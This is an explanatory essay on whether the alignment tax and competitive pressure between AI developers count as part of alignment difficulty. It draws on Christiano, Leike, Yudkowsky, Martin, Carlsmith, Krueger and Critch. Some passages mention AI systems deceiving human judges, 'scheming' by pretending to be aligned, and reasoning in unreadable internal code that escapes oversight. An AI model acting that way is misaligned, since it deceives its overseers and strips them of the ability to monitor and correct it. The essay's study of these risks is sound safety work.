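# Whether the alignment tax and competitive pressure count as part of alignment difficulty

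## What are the alignment tax and competitive pressure?

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, rather than conflicting goals of its own. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who worked on the problem at OpenAI, described it in the 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions* as building AI systems that try to do what we want them to do. Some goals are easy to train into a system, such as raising profits, attracting visits to a website or getting users to press a button that marks the answer as good. Getting a system to try to help people govern better is harder for technical reasons. Christiano feared a world in which machines make most of the decisions and steer it towards profits and button presses. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) treats alignment as the extent to which a system acts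 as its developer intended.

When writers call alignment easy or hard, some mean only the difficulty of finding a method that works. Others include the alignment tax, which is what a developer gives up to use the method, or the likelihood that competing developers will accept that tax. Competitive pressure is a large part of what may stop a developer from accepting it.

### The alignment tax

The alignment tax, which some authors call the "safety tax", is what someone gives up, in money or otherwise, by having an aligned system instead of an unaligned one of the same kind. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a wiki entry on a forum that hosts much of this debate, lists developer time, extra computing and lost performance. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to "Current work in AI alignment", a talk that Christiano gave in San Francisco on 29 August 2019, in which he credited the idea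 to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano said that a person may want an AI system that robustly tries to do what they want and is also competent. When they have to compromise between the two, the tax is the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

Yudkowsky had earlier put a similar idea in terms of time. His Alignment Forum page *Aligning adds time*, which the EA Forum's *Alignment tax* dates to 22 February 2017, compares two projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. The other cuts every corner. Yudkowsky proposes that the careful project takes at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. So if the corner-cutters need three years, the careful project needs at least four and a half, and if they need ten, it needs at least twelve. He argued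 mainly from other kinds of engineering where strict reliability is expensive, such as a space probe that nobody can correct after launch, or NASA software that cost a hundred times as much per line to write almost free of bugs. He had no pair of AI projects to compare, so the 50% is a judgement about what is normal in difficult projects.

With no alignment tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, and a developer has no reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning a system removes all of its performance, so a developer either deploys an unaligned system or gets no benefit from AI. The LessWrong entry describes alignment in that case as functionally impossible. This makes it awkward to separate the tax from feasibility completely, since anyone who leaves the tax out of "difficulty" still has to decide how much performance a method can remove before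 it no longer counts as a way to align the system.

Christiano distinguished between paying the tax and reducing it. Paying it may mean persuading individual developers or helping groups of them coordinate so that they pay together. Researchers can reduce it by advancing the algorithms they know how to align ahead of the rest, or by making existing algorithms easier to align. According to LessWrong, the tax is low enough when developers would be willing to pay what remains, so the target for technical work also depends on what developers will accept.

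Christiano's Arbital essay *Technical and social approaches to AI safety* gives rough numbers for how much of each response is necessary. He thought that society had a good chance of handling a 10% gap in efficiency between safe and unsafe systems, but was pretty unlikely to handle a tenfold gap, because people who invest in the more productive unsafe systems have more to reinvest. He estimated that a tenfold advantage in productivity would multiply their share of influence by somewhere between 30 and 1,000 in a decade. He concluded that researchers should aim for safe systems with about 90% of the efficiency of the best unsafe ones and could leave the remaining gap to social measures. These figures are one researcher's guesses from a deliberately simple model, but even without them it is plausible that a smaller tax requires less coordination.

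### Three forms of the tax

Writers do not always mean the same thing by "alignment tax". *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) measures it by how complex a technique is to implement and how much it degrades general capabilities. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats it as extra computing and time that slow development. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, divided the tax into three forms in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

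The performance tax is the loss of ability that alignment causes. If an unaligned model scores Z on some task and the aligned version scores less, the difference is the performance tax on that task. Leike preferred to measure the tax as the extra computing the aligned model needs, when it runs, to get back to Z, because computing has a price. If the model has to produce two answers to every question and keep the better one, it uses twice the computing, which is a tax of 100%. Leike also puts the tax at 40% for a model that has to produce four answers on a tenth of all tasks, but counted as in the first example it would be 30%, since only three of the four answers are extra. The tax can also be negative, because alignment training sometimes improves a model's scores.

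The development tax is what a developer spends on aligning the model: researchers' time, computing, and pay for the people who rate its answers. Leike thought most of this cost did not depend on the model's size, so it should be a smaller share of the total for a larger, more expensive model. The delay tax, which he called the time-to-deployment tax, is the time it takes to get from a trained but unaligned model to one aligned well enough to release.

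Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI futures, had divided competitiveness in a similar way. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) calls a system performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as competing systems, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build or operate, and date-competitive if its makers can have it ready as soon as the others or not much later. A performance tax makes a system less performance-competitive, a development tax makes it less cost-competitive, and a delay tax makes it less date-competitive.

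The match is not exact. Kokotajlo counts the expense of running a system as part of cost, whereas Leike treats extra computing at run time as one way to express the performance tax. They also use different baselines. Leike compares an aligned model with the unaligned model the same developer could have released, while Kokotajlo compares a system with its competitors' systems. If every developer adds the same three months of alignment work, each incurs a delay tax, but none becomes less date-competitive.

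The kind of competition determines which form of the tax does the most damage. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a system that reaches a certain level improves so fast that its owners gain control of the future. A project that arrives 100 days later loses, even if its system is twice as capable at half the price. In another, the world economy fills with AI systems over several decades, and the date matters much less than cost and performance. Leike argued that AI systems that do alignment research can bear a heavy performance tax because they do not compete for customers. If the computing for this research would otherwise cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a tax of 1,000% would raise that to only 11%.

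### Competitive pressure

Competitive pressure is the loss a developer or state expects if it bears the alignment tax and its rivals do not. Suppose two firms have equally capable systems that each need six more months of alignment work. Each firm can delay its release to do the work or release now. The invented figures below show each firm's expected profit after the cost of any accidents, with firm A's profit first.

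| | B delays | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A delays | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| A releases now | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B delays, A earns 8 by releasing now and 6 by delaying. If B releases now, A earns 3 by releasing too and 1 by delaying. Releasing now is better for A in either case, and B is in the same position, so both firms release and earn 3, when they would each have earned 6 by delaying. The delay tax is six months in every case. The competitive pressure on A is the 2 that it loses by delaying while B releases.

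Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of strategic scenarios for testing AI models, uses it to represent capability races, but uses another game, the Stag Hunt, to represent the adoption of safe practices. Our example becomes a Stag Hunt if customers distrust a product whose maker skipped the alignment work, so that a firm releasing alone earns 5 instead of 8. Each firm then prefers to delay if it expects the other to. The tax is still six months, but the firms may accept this delay if they can reassure each other that both will wait.

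Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in markets where customers can switch easily between suppliers. He pointed to OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with cautious restrictions and found fewer users than two less restricted rivals, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. He added that this was only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways. Christiano's view that society can probably handle a gap of that size is compatible with this, because the two assumed different conditions. Leike was describing a firm that accepts the tax alone in a market without common standards, while Christiano was allowing for regulation and informal cooperation among researchers, which change what the firm loses.

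Competition can also favour alignment. Leike reported that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, to similarly sized models without that training. Fear of an accident may also favour alignment. One comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, is that developers will want to avoid an AI version of the Three Mile Island reactor accident and the backlash that would follow. But another expert in the survey attributed quite severe harm scenarios to cutting corners on safety under competition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautiously concludes that competition does not always reduce safety, and that its effects need to be established in each setting.

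Developers would be reluctant to accept the alignment tax even if they had no rivals. Customers would still value a weaker model less, and each day of delay would cost the developer sales. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that competitive pressure was "in some sense" the only reason there was a problem, but added that some of the problem would remain without it because people want to be richer next year. He guessed that the problem might then be a third as large.

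### Five questions about difficulty

The question "how hard is alignment?" can run together at least five others.

- Does a method exist? Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on the subject, does not deny it. In *AGI Ruin* he claims no difficulty that human science could not overcome with a hundred years and unlimited retries.
- Can researchers find it in time? This is where Yudkowsky's pessimism lies. He thinks that we are not on course to solve the problem in practice, on the first attempt that matters.
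- What does the method cost? This is the alignment tax. Yudkowsky's page of 2017 allows that alignment could be easy in theory and still take 50% more development time.
- What does a developer lose by paying? The answer depends on its rivals, and above all on its lead, the time by which it is ahead of the next developer. *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn* contains the argument that, because alignment adds so much development time, a safety-conscious group needs more than a year of lead.
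- Will developers pay? A firm may pay at a loss out of conviction or because the law requires it, and another may refuse a tax that it could easily afford. The machine-learning researcher David Krueger (2023), in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, argued that AI safety is not a purely technical problem, because safety is expensive and is also a common good, so that developers lack a proper incentive to invest enough in it.

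These questions can have different answers. Researchers might find a method in time that adds only three months to a project, and a developer with a rival one month behind might still skip it. But the questions are related. Whether researchers find a method in time depends partly on how developers behave, because competition affects how fast developers build more capable systems and therefore how long researchers have. Leike observed that if alignment research cannot keep up, the alternative is to slow or pause AI progress, which he considered a very difficult coordination problem.

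People can agree that all five questions matter to how AI turns out and still disagree about which of them are about the difficulty of alignment. Christiano emphasized competition, but he still separated some of these questions. When he listed the main sources of uncertainty about the future, he put how hard the problem is first and how people behave second. Other researchers count incentives and adoption as part of the difficulty.

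This choice of definition affects what a listener can infer from "alignment is probably easy". If the speaker means that researchers will probably find a method, the method could still carry a large tax, and developers could still refuse to use it. A government official who took the claim as a forecast that AI will probably go well might drop plans for common safety standards, although the speaker had said nothing about whether firms would use the method without such standards. "Alignment is probably hard" can mislead in a similar way if the speaker is worried about competition between firms and a funder responds by paying only for more technical research.

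## What do technical definitions of difficulty count?

A technical definition of alignment difficulty counts facts about AI systems and the methods for aligning them, but not whether anyone uses those methods. Writers who accept that limit still disagree about whether to count the alignment tax.

### Definitions that leave out the tax

In 2018 Christiano deliberately defined the alignment problem narrowly, as building powerful AI systems that try to do what their operators want. He called this property "intent alignment" in a podcast interview, Filan and Christiano (2021). His stereotypical example of failure there was a system that wants a lot of paperclips in the long run while humanity wants to flourish.

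The definition concerns a system's motives, not its knowledge or ability. In Christiano's example, an assistant buys apples because it believes the operator likes them, when the operator really prefers oranges. The assistant is mistaken but still aligned, because it was trying to do what the operator wanted. Knowing more about the operator's tastes would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one.

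Christiano's definition of "aligned" does not count the alignment tax. If a firm can build a system that tries to do what its users want, that system is aligned even if it needs ten times as much computing as an unaligned one. The tax matters only because the problem is to build a system that is also "powerful". If alignment reduced performance so much that the system was no longer powerful, the firm would not have solved the problem. Christiano's 90% target for the efficiency of safe systems describes how efficient a solution must be to be useful, and is not part of his definition of "aligned".

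Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) rates possible worlds instead of individual systems. It expands on an informal scale from Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, which ran from very easy to impossible. Martin defines each level by the technique that would be enough to align transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world drastically. The technique at each level generally includes those from the levels below it.

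| Level | What is enough to align the system |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training that avoids clearly bad goals |
| 2 | Careful human feedback on the system's behaviour in many situations |
| 3 | Human feedback plus feedback from other AI systems (constitutional AI) |
| 4 | Scalable oversight, which helps people supervise work they could not judge unaided |
| 5 | Scalable oversight that AI research assistants have improved |
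| 6 | Oversight that also inspects the system's internal processes |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous but contained systems |
| 8 | A theory, worked out in advance, of how systems generalise from their training |
| 9 | A new kind of AI in place of deep learning, the basis of today's systems |
| 10 | Nothing, because alignment is impossible in principle |

Above level 3, Martin assumes that a system which earns perfect marks from human judges has probably learned to deceive them, so good behaviour is no longer evidence of alignment. Above level 7, he assumes that systems become much more capable so suddenly that experiments on weaker ones do not help. The scale is ordinal, so level 8 is harder than level 4 but not necessarily twice as hard. Martin suspected that there were big jumps in difficulty between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8.

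He defined alignment difficulty as the "degree of complexity and effort required" to guide an AI system well enough to reduce the risks from unaligned ones. His levels rank techniques without measuring the alignment tax, even though the definition mentions effort. For example, human feedback might be enough in two different worlds, but take a week and improve the product in one, and take experts a year in the other. Both worlds would be at level 2 despite their very different delay taxes.

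According to Martin's follow-up, *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024), methods at higher levels cost more to develop and to verify, until thorough work becomes too expensive for most institutions. One reason is that nobody has yet observed the failures these methods are supposed to prevent, so researchers have to use toy models that may not be representative. In this account, high cost is a consequence of a high difficulty level, and the connection may be fairly loose. A commenter pointed out that constitutional AI is much more complex than human feedback alone but might not be much harder for a firm to use, since AI systems do some of the work. Martin accepted that automation could change the cost substantially, and added that if a level 4 method can align a system that then automates the level 6 research, the actual difficulty is only 4.

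Martin excluded competitive pressure from his scale. In a footnote to the first article, he acknowledged that strong economic pressure to build systems with crude, measurable goals could make even a level 2 world hard to manage, but said that his scale was about technical alignment, not the whole difficulty of surviving AI. According to the follow-up, it "is not an alignment failure" when developers knowingly hand decisions to systems with bad goals because of a race. Whether people use aligned systems to reduce risk is a separate matter, which Martin calls the deployment problem.

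But competition still affects the level indirectly. The follow-up requires aligned AI to be capable of "high-impact tasks" that reduce the overall risk from AI, such as making computer systems secure against any attacker, and the difficulty of these tasks depends partly on what other people are doing. In the comments, Martin listed hostile states, leaked models and the speed at which dangerous technology spreads, and said he was pretending all such factors were fixed. The scale therefore has to assume some social situation, even though it is designed to leave the social situation out. Protecting the world from one careless developer may require a less capable system than protecting it from hundreds, and a less capable system may be easier to align.

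### The extra time in Yudkowsky's proposition

Yudkowsky's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), published on the website Arbital, is about the size of the alignment tax for artificial general intelligence (AGI). He did not say who would bear that tax. He claims that, with the same ideas and similar computing resources, a careful project with more than a 25% chance of success ordinarily takes longer than one that cuts corners, by at least 50% more serial time or two years, whichever is less. Serial time is time spent on steps that have to follow one another, so hiring more people does not necessarily shorten it.

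If the corner-cutting project takes *T* years, the minimum extra time is the smaller of *T*/2 and 2.

| Corner-cutting project | Half of that time | Minimum extra time | Careful project | Extra time as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 year | 1 year | 3 years | 50% |
| 4 years | 2 years | 2 years | 6 years | 50% |
| 6 years | 3 years | 2 years | 8 years | 33% |

The two limits are equal for a four-year project. For longer projects, the minimum extra time stays at two years and becomes a smaller share of the total, so quoting the proposition simply as "alignment takes 50% longer" is misleading.

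The success condition is also weak, since a project with a 26% chance of success meets it. A project that wanted a 90% chance would presumably need longer, so the size of the tax depends on the safety standard chosen. The careful project also only has to produce an aligned advanced AI, while the other produces what Yudkowsky calls an unlimited superintelligence. If the aligned system were less capable, there would be a performance tax in addition to the delay.

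The comparison does not depend on competition. The corner-cutting project is a baseline, and the careful project would need the same extra time even if it had no rivals.

Yudkowsky argues for the figure partly by listing demands that slow engineering, such as avoiding even one catastrophic failure and behaving reliably in new conditions that nobody can test in advance. He thinks any one such demand, if strong, normally adds at least 50% to development time. According to a side comment on the Arbital page, a project facing two or more would need unusual luck to avoid that delay. Yudkowsky suggests that a careful team might spend the extra time building a second AI, trained on different data, to inspect the first. It might also send every major action through human reviewers, which limits how fast the system can work. When something strange happens, the careful team stops to find out why, while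 a hastier team would try different patches until the program seemed to run again.

He tries to count only the delay that safety requires. With hospital equipment, for example, he separates the extra cost of useful testing from that of bureaucracy, and guesses that the useful part alone is probably over 50%. This keeps the estimate technical, although it may be hard to tell which approvals a project could have done without.

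Alignment could, as Yudkowsky remarks, be easy in theory and still take 50% longer in practice. Even if a property is simple to describe and engineers know in principle how to produce it, they still have to make new software have that property the first time it runs in conditions they could not fully test. Yudkowsky compares this to asking a project manager for a feature that affects every part of a program and must be highly reliable. Few managers would promise to deliver it in only 10% more time than a version that omitted the feature and took every shortcut.

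Ranking worlds by the technique that alignment requires can give a different order from ranking them by alignment tax. A world at Martin's level 2 could still have a 50% delay tax if developers had to collect human feedback in a great many situations and check the results. A world at level 8 might need decades of theoretical research, but applying the finished theory might add almost no tax to each new system. The level 2 world is therefore easier if difficulty means the technique required, but harder if it means only the tax on each system once the method is known.

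### Where Carlsmith draws the line

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith counts the size of the alignment tax as part of how hard the problem is, but not anyone's willingness to accept it. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), he distinguishes a problem profile from a competence profile. The problem profile consists of the technical facts that determine how hard alignment is. It is "set by Nature", and nobody controls it. It includes which kinds of training lead to "scheming", where an AI system pretends to be aligned while it pursues other goals, and which training errors produce which kinds of misalignment. It also includes the "competitiveness hit" from keeping an AI agent's reasoning in a form that people can read.

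That last item is an alignment tax. Many AI systems work through a problem in written steps, which gives people a chance to notice a bad plan. Suppose a developer could get 20% more work from the same computing power by letting its system reason in an internal code that nobody can read. The 20% gain is part of the problem profile, but whether the developer gives it up is part of the competence profile, which is the range of problem profiles that civilization would get through without losing control of AI.

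Carlsmith explains civilization's competence mainly by three factors. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given development is. Capability restraint is the ability to slow or stop development when safety requires it, and it includes caution by a single firm, agreements between firms, government enforcement, limits on computing and public boycotts. Carlsmith notes that developers may take greater risks because they worry about others gaining power or market share. Under his division, this lowers civilization's competence and leaves the problem's difficulty unchanged.

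The size of the tax and developers' willingness to accept it cannot be completely separated, because safety progress also lowers the tax on developing a given capability safely. Suppose researchers find a way to cut the loss from readable reasoning from 20% to 5%. Developers now face a lower tax, but the problem profile is the same, since the better method was always possible and people had just not found it. When someone says that the tax is part of the difficulty, they could mean the tax with the best method that exists in principle, which is entirely outside our control, or the tax with the best method known today, which research can lower.

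Carlsmith does consider competition when he defines what it means to solve the problem. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* describes "fully competitive safety", in which a developer can keep building more powerful systems safely and still keep up with extremely incautious rivals. This requires an extremely low tax. Carlsmith asks only for "adequately competitive safety", where the tax is low enough in the actual competitive landscape that nobody loses control of AI. The same method may therefore be good enough for a developer with a long lead but not for one with a short lead, even though the problem profile is the same. Carlsmith combines the two profiles when he considers the total risk, so he can account for competition without counting it as part of the problem's hardness.

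### A tax that changes as AI improves

So far we have treated the tax as a single number, but it may change as AI becomes more capable. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who works on risks from advanced technology, represents this with a safety tax function, which gives the investment in safety needed to avert the risk at each level of a dangerous technology's capability. If we measure capability by the total invested in it to date, we can divide the safety investment by that total to get the tax as a percentage.

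Cotton-Barratt calls some problems "once-and-done". For example, after builders learned to use fire-resistant materials, they could keep using them in much larger buildings. Other problems are ongoing, such as computer security, where defenders have to keep investing because each advance in the underlying technology gives attackers new ways in. The invented figures below show the safety investment required in each case, and in a third case where the tax rises to a peak and then falls to a lower level.

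| Investment in capability so far | Once-and-done | Ongoing | Peak in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.5 billion (50%) | $0.1 billion (10%) | $0.1 billion (10%) |
| $10 billion | $0.5 billion (5%) | $1 billion (10%) | $20 billion (200%) |
| $100 billion | $0.5 billion (0.5%) | $10 billion (10%) | $30 billion (30%) |

Many problems have some of both features. For instance, error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, but they make every transmission slightly less efficient.

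These shapes help explain why some writers see no need to include the tax. If alignment only has to be solved once, the tax eventually becomes trivial, and it makes sense to ask mainly whether researchers can find a solution. But if alignment is an ongoing problem with a large permanent tax, it may never be solved, and a definition that covers only finding a method omits much of what makes the problem hard.

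Cotton-Barratt thinks the safety tax typically peaks partway through a technology's development. Weak technologies need little safety work. Developers of mature technologies pay only for precautions, because nothing important is left to discover about safety. In between, developers also have to pay for research. He suggests that the height of the peak matters most for whether people can coordinate to pay, followed by how suddenly it arrives, how long it lasts and how high the permanent tax is. Society should manage a tax that never exceeds 0.1% relatively easily, but a peak of 1,000 times the investment in capability would need very serious coordination. The shape of the function is a technical matter, but this ranking depends on how people behave.

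He expects the peak for AI to come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. If he is right, a low tax on current systems is weak evidence about how high the tax will get. He also draws separate curves for different levels of acceptable risk, and thinks these curves may be far apart for AI because we may have little idea how hard the problem is.

The tax can also vary between tasks. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* (2026) argues that developers could reserve very expensive precautions for the few actions that might lead to catastrophe. If a precaution makes an action 100 times as expensive but developers use it for only 0.1% of actions, the average cost is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 100 = 1.099 times the original, a tax of about 10%. This depends on developers being able to identify the dangerous actions or confine them to a small part of the work. If they needed the precaution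 for 1% of actions, the tax would be about 99%. The article says that risk might be spread too widely for the idea to work, but that this is unlikely.

How widely the danger is spread depends partly on the technology, but firms can also arrange their work to concentrate it, much as they give only a few trusted employees direct access to the bank account. A technical estimate of the alignment tax therefore has to include an assumption about how developers use a method, and it is reasonable to assume that they use it efficiently.

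### The case for a technical boundary

One argument for a technical definition is that policy does not change the difficulty it describes. If governments agreed tomorrow to require readable reasoning in every advanced AI system, many more developers would adopt it, but each would give up as much performance as it would have the day before. People who disagree about what governments will do can still compare their estimates of that loss, and an experiment can show that an estimate is wrong. If "difficulty" also included the chance of an agreement, a change of government could make alignment harder without any change in AI systems or in what researchers know about them.

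Policy can change which systems developers build. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* suggests that constitutional AI might be enough to align a language model but fail on an equally capable system trained mainly by trial and error. If so, a law that favoured language models could lower the level of difficulty developers face. Policy can also fund research that finds cheaper methods. But it cannot change how hard each kind of system is to align, or what each possible method would cost. Carlsmith's problem profile is useful because it can include all of these facts, whichever systems people build.

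The other argument for a technical definition is that it helps researchers choose what to work on. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* recommends different work for different parts of its scale. If alignment is easy, more resources should go to problems such as misuse and geopolitics. In the middle of the scale, researchers should push harder on oversight and interpretability (the study of a system's internal processes), while governance gives the leading projects time to use the results. If alignment is very hard, the priority is to show this convincingly enough to motivate people to stop. This advice works because the levels describe the technical problem. If "hard" could also mean that competition was intense, a researcher who learned that alignment was hard would not know whether to look for a new technique or help negotiate an agreement.

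A second argument also favours including the size of the tax. A laboratory that makes a working method ten times cheaper has done technical work, which might determine whether anyone can afford to use the method. By Christiano's definition the systems are no more aligned than before, and on Martin's scale the world stays at the same level. If the cost counts as part of the difficulty, the laboratory has made alignment easier, which is a more natural description of its work.

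Critics of narrow definitions worry that people will neglect whatever falls outside them. When Christiano proposed his, the researcher Wei Dai objected that it moved urgent problems, such as protecting people's values from manipulation by AI, out of "alignment" and implied that they mattered less. Christiano replied that he wanted to discuss the problems separately and compare them, and agreed that a definition shouldn't be used to settle which research deserves priority. Similarly, a definition that excludes competition leaves open how much competition matters.

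## Why do some researchers count incentives and adoption as well?

A sociotechnical approach studies a technology together with the people and organisations around it, so a sociotechnical definition of alignment difficulty includes incentives, competition and adoption as well as the technical facts. In *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, Curtis, Iyer and colleagues view AI systems as parts of larger systems that also contain people. To judge whether a product is safe, they would look at the model, the firm that sells the product and the rules that bind the firm.

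Most researchers who argue this way write about safety or risk, and few claim that competition makes alignment itself harder. An argument for a sociotechnical definition has to show that leaving out incentives leads people to misjudge how hard alignment is, not only how dangerous AI is.

### Who receives a technical result

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024) that no field of technical research, including alignment, is certain to help humanity. An AI system that does what its user intends can help that user build an unsafe one, for instance by writing the code. Tools for inspecting a model's internal processes help developers understand what they are building, which also lets them build it faster. A truthful system will answer the questions of someone working on something dangerous.

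Critch added that advances in alignment almost always bring more capable AI sooner, because companies immediately use them to improve their products and their own programming tools. He did not think this was always bad, and he was happy with how quickly OpenAI released GPT-4 because it helped the public understand what was happening in AI. He claimed that telling whether a result will help requires some model of who will use it and how.

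A commenter replied that if an obedient AI system destroys the world on its user's orders, people have succeeded in aligning it and things have gone wrong anyway. The commenter accepted that this depends on the definition of alignment, but thought obedience was still worth studying by itself if badly specified goals are a much larger danger than the wrong people giving orders. But comparing those dangers requires guessing who will give the orders, which is already a rough social model, so the reply doesn't refute Critch's main claim.

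But that claim is about what happens after the research succeeds. Suppose a laboratory finds a way to make any AI system obedient. The result may do good if careful developers get it first and harm if careless ones do, but the laboratory had to do the same work either way. Critch also asked his readers to keep "alignment", "technical safety" and "existential safety" apart, and warned that large alliances tend to blur such terms to recruit people. His advice is hard to reconcile with a definition that puts all three under "alignment difficulty".

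### Deploying systems before anyone can trust them

Krueger argued in his talk that progress on alignment can increase the danger for a while. Nobody has a reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it does nothing useful. As alignment improves, the system starts to do valuable work, but it still makes mistakes and its developers do not know how it works. They now have a strong incentive to deploy it before anyone should trust it. Krueger calls this stage the "ditch of danger".

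He illustrated the incentive with a developer who can make a billion dollars from a system that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With about 8 billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths. If the developer values each life, including their own, at $10 million, the risk to their own life costs them $10, while the risk to everyone alive costs $80 billion, not counting future generations. A developer who ignores other people comes out almost a billion dollars ahead, but the world loses $79 billion unless the customers gain at least that much. The billion dollars alone would cover the expected deaths only if a life were worth less than $125,000.

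Such a developer would also accept very little alignment tax. Using the same numbers, a method that removed the risk entirely would be worth $80 billion to the world, but a purely selfish developer would pay only $10 for it. Even a simple and extremely cheap method could therefore go unused. The threat of a lawsuit would not help much either, because nobody would be left to sue if the catastrophe happened.

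Krueger said that if systems like this exist, "we're probably all going to die very quickly". But if developers deployed a thousand of them, each with an independent one-in-a-million risk, the total risk would be about 0.1%. Reaching 63% would take a million deployments, which at a billion dollars each would earn several times what the world economy produces in a year. His conclusion therefore depends on a larger risk per system than the one in his example. That is possible, because a developer who thinks this way would also accept much worse odds.

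Developers have a commercial reason to fix many failures short of catastrophe, because a system that leaks data or gives dangerous advice loses customers. This helps if the same fixes also prevent catastrophes. But if they mostly remove the faults that customers notice, the system becomes more attractive to deploy without becoming much more trustworthy.

How much alignment must improve before a useful system is also trustworthy is a technical question, but whether developers wait until then depends on their incentives. Krueger's argument gives good reason to expect that many won't wait, so the risk can rise even while alignment research is going well. It gives no reason to think that the remaining research has become harder.

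Krueger himself uses "alignment" in a narrow sense, since he said that alignment alone would not solve these problems. He compared everyone having AI aligned with them to everyone waking up a thousand times smarter. People would then exploit weaknesses in laws and norms that they are not clever enough to exploit today. If only the head of one AI company woke up smarter, as might happen with AI aligned with its developer, that person would have extreme power.

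### Danger from interactions among developers

Of the works discussed here, Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) comes closest to a sociotechnical definition of difficulty. They call AI "prepotent" if its deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and no group of people could stop or reverse the change. They then ask how difficult it is to ensure that humanity would survive the deployment of such AI. Since they count prepotent AI as misaligned exactly when humanity could not survive it, they are also asking how difficult alignment is.

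They answer that it depends on collective effort. In their statistical picture, the technology people deploy is a draw from a range of technologies they might have deployed, and coordinated safety work changes that range. If the whole research community worked seriously on human survival, that might be enough, and they ask whether less care would do. They leave this question open because answering it would require relating the fragility of human life to the "coordinated aptitude" of AI researchers and developers worldwide.

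Within the same passage, however, Critch and Krueger go from asking how difficult survival is to asking how likely humanity is to be unable to survive. These are different questions. Studying improves a student's chance of passing an exam, but it doesn't make the exam easier. Most of what Critch and Krueger say about coordinated effort concerns humanity's chance of surviving. Carlsmith separates the two questions by describing civilization's competence in its own profile.

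One of their scenarios is harder to divide in this way. Group A deploys a powerful system that manages machine-learning projects online. The system is not prepotent because it lacks an important ability. At about the same time, group B publishes an open-source algorithm. A's system finds the algorithm and uses it to acquire the missing ability. Neither group built a prepotent system or worked to make the combined one safe, though each may have aligned its own product well enough for the conditions it expected.

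Here the other developers affect what has to be aligned. A method that would be good enough if A were the only developer is not good enough if A's system can pick up whatever B releases. A defender of the technical definition can still describe the task as a harder technical problem, that of finding a method that keeps A's system safe under any algorithm others might publish. But we know this is the problem to solve only because we know something about the other developers, so anyone giving a technical estimate has to state what they assume about those developers.

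Critch and Krueger expect this kind of complication to be common. Once one person can delegate work to one powerful AI system, others will want a share in controlling it, its makers will want to sell copies, and competing groups will try to reproduce it. On the optimistic view they describe, people can coordinate the use of all these systems by ordinary political means, as they did in 1987 when they agreed to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. On the pessimistic view, the interactions will be too fast and too strange for that, as in the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, which involved competing firms' trading algorithms. They do not say which view is right, but they recommend technical work on systems with many owners in case the pessimistic one is. In an interview about the agenda, the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch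 on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch named harm to outsiders from competing developers and AI systems as the most likely source of existential risk.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, also see danger in how developers interact, but they write about risk and hardly mention difficulty. They argue that people usually sort AI risks into accidents and misuse, and so pay attention only to the last step before the harm. They add a structural perspective, which looks at the incentives and pressures behind that step. In many situations, they suggest, changing one person's or firm's behavior would barely change the risk, because someone else under the same pressure would do something similar. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

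Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but later investigations found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that better technology would not have been enough unless these pressures also changed, and that safety is a political challenge as well as a technical one.

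The Uber case supports these researchers on risk, but it also shows why it helps to keep the causes separate. The engineers chose not to use a braking method that would probably have worked. Part of their reason was technical, since the brake reacted too often, and leaving it on would have had less of a downside if it had given fewer false alarms. In the terms used here, the brake had a performance tax, and competitive pressure made the engineers unwilling to accept it. Saying only that safe braking was hard for Uber would leave out both causes.

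The term "structural" also raises a question of blame. In a comment on Krueger's *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said it sounds to him as though no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. He pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Uber's engineers may have switched off the brake because of competition, but competition did not force them to.

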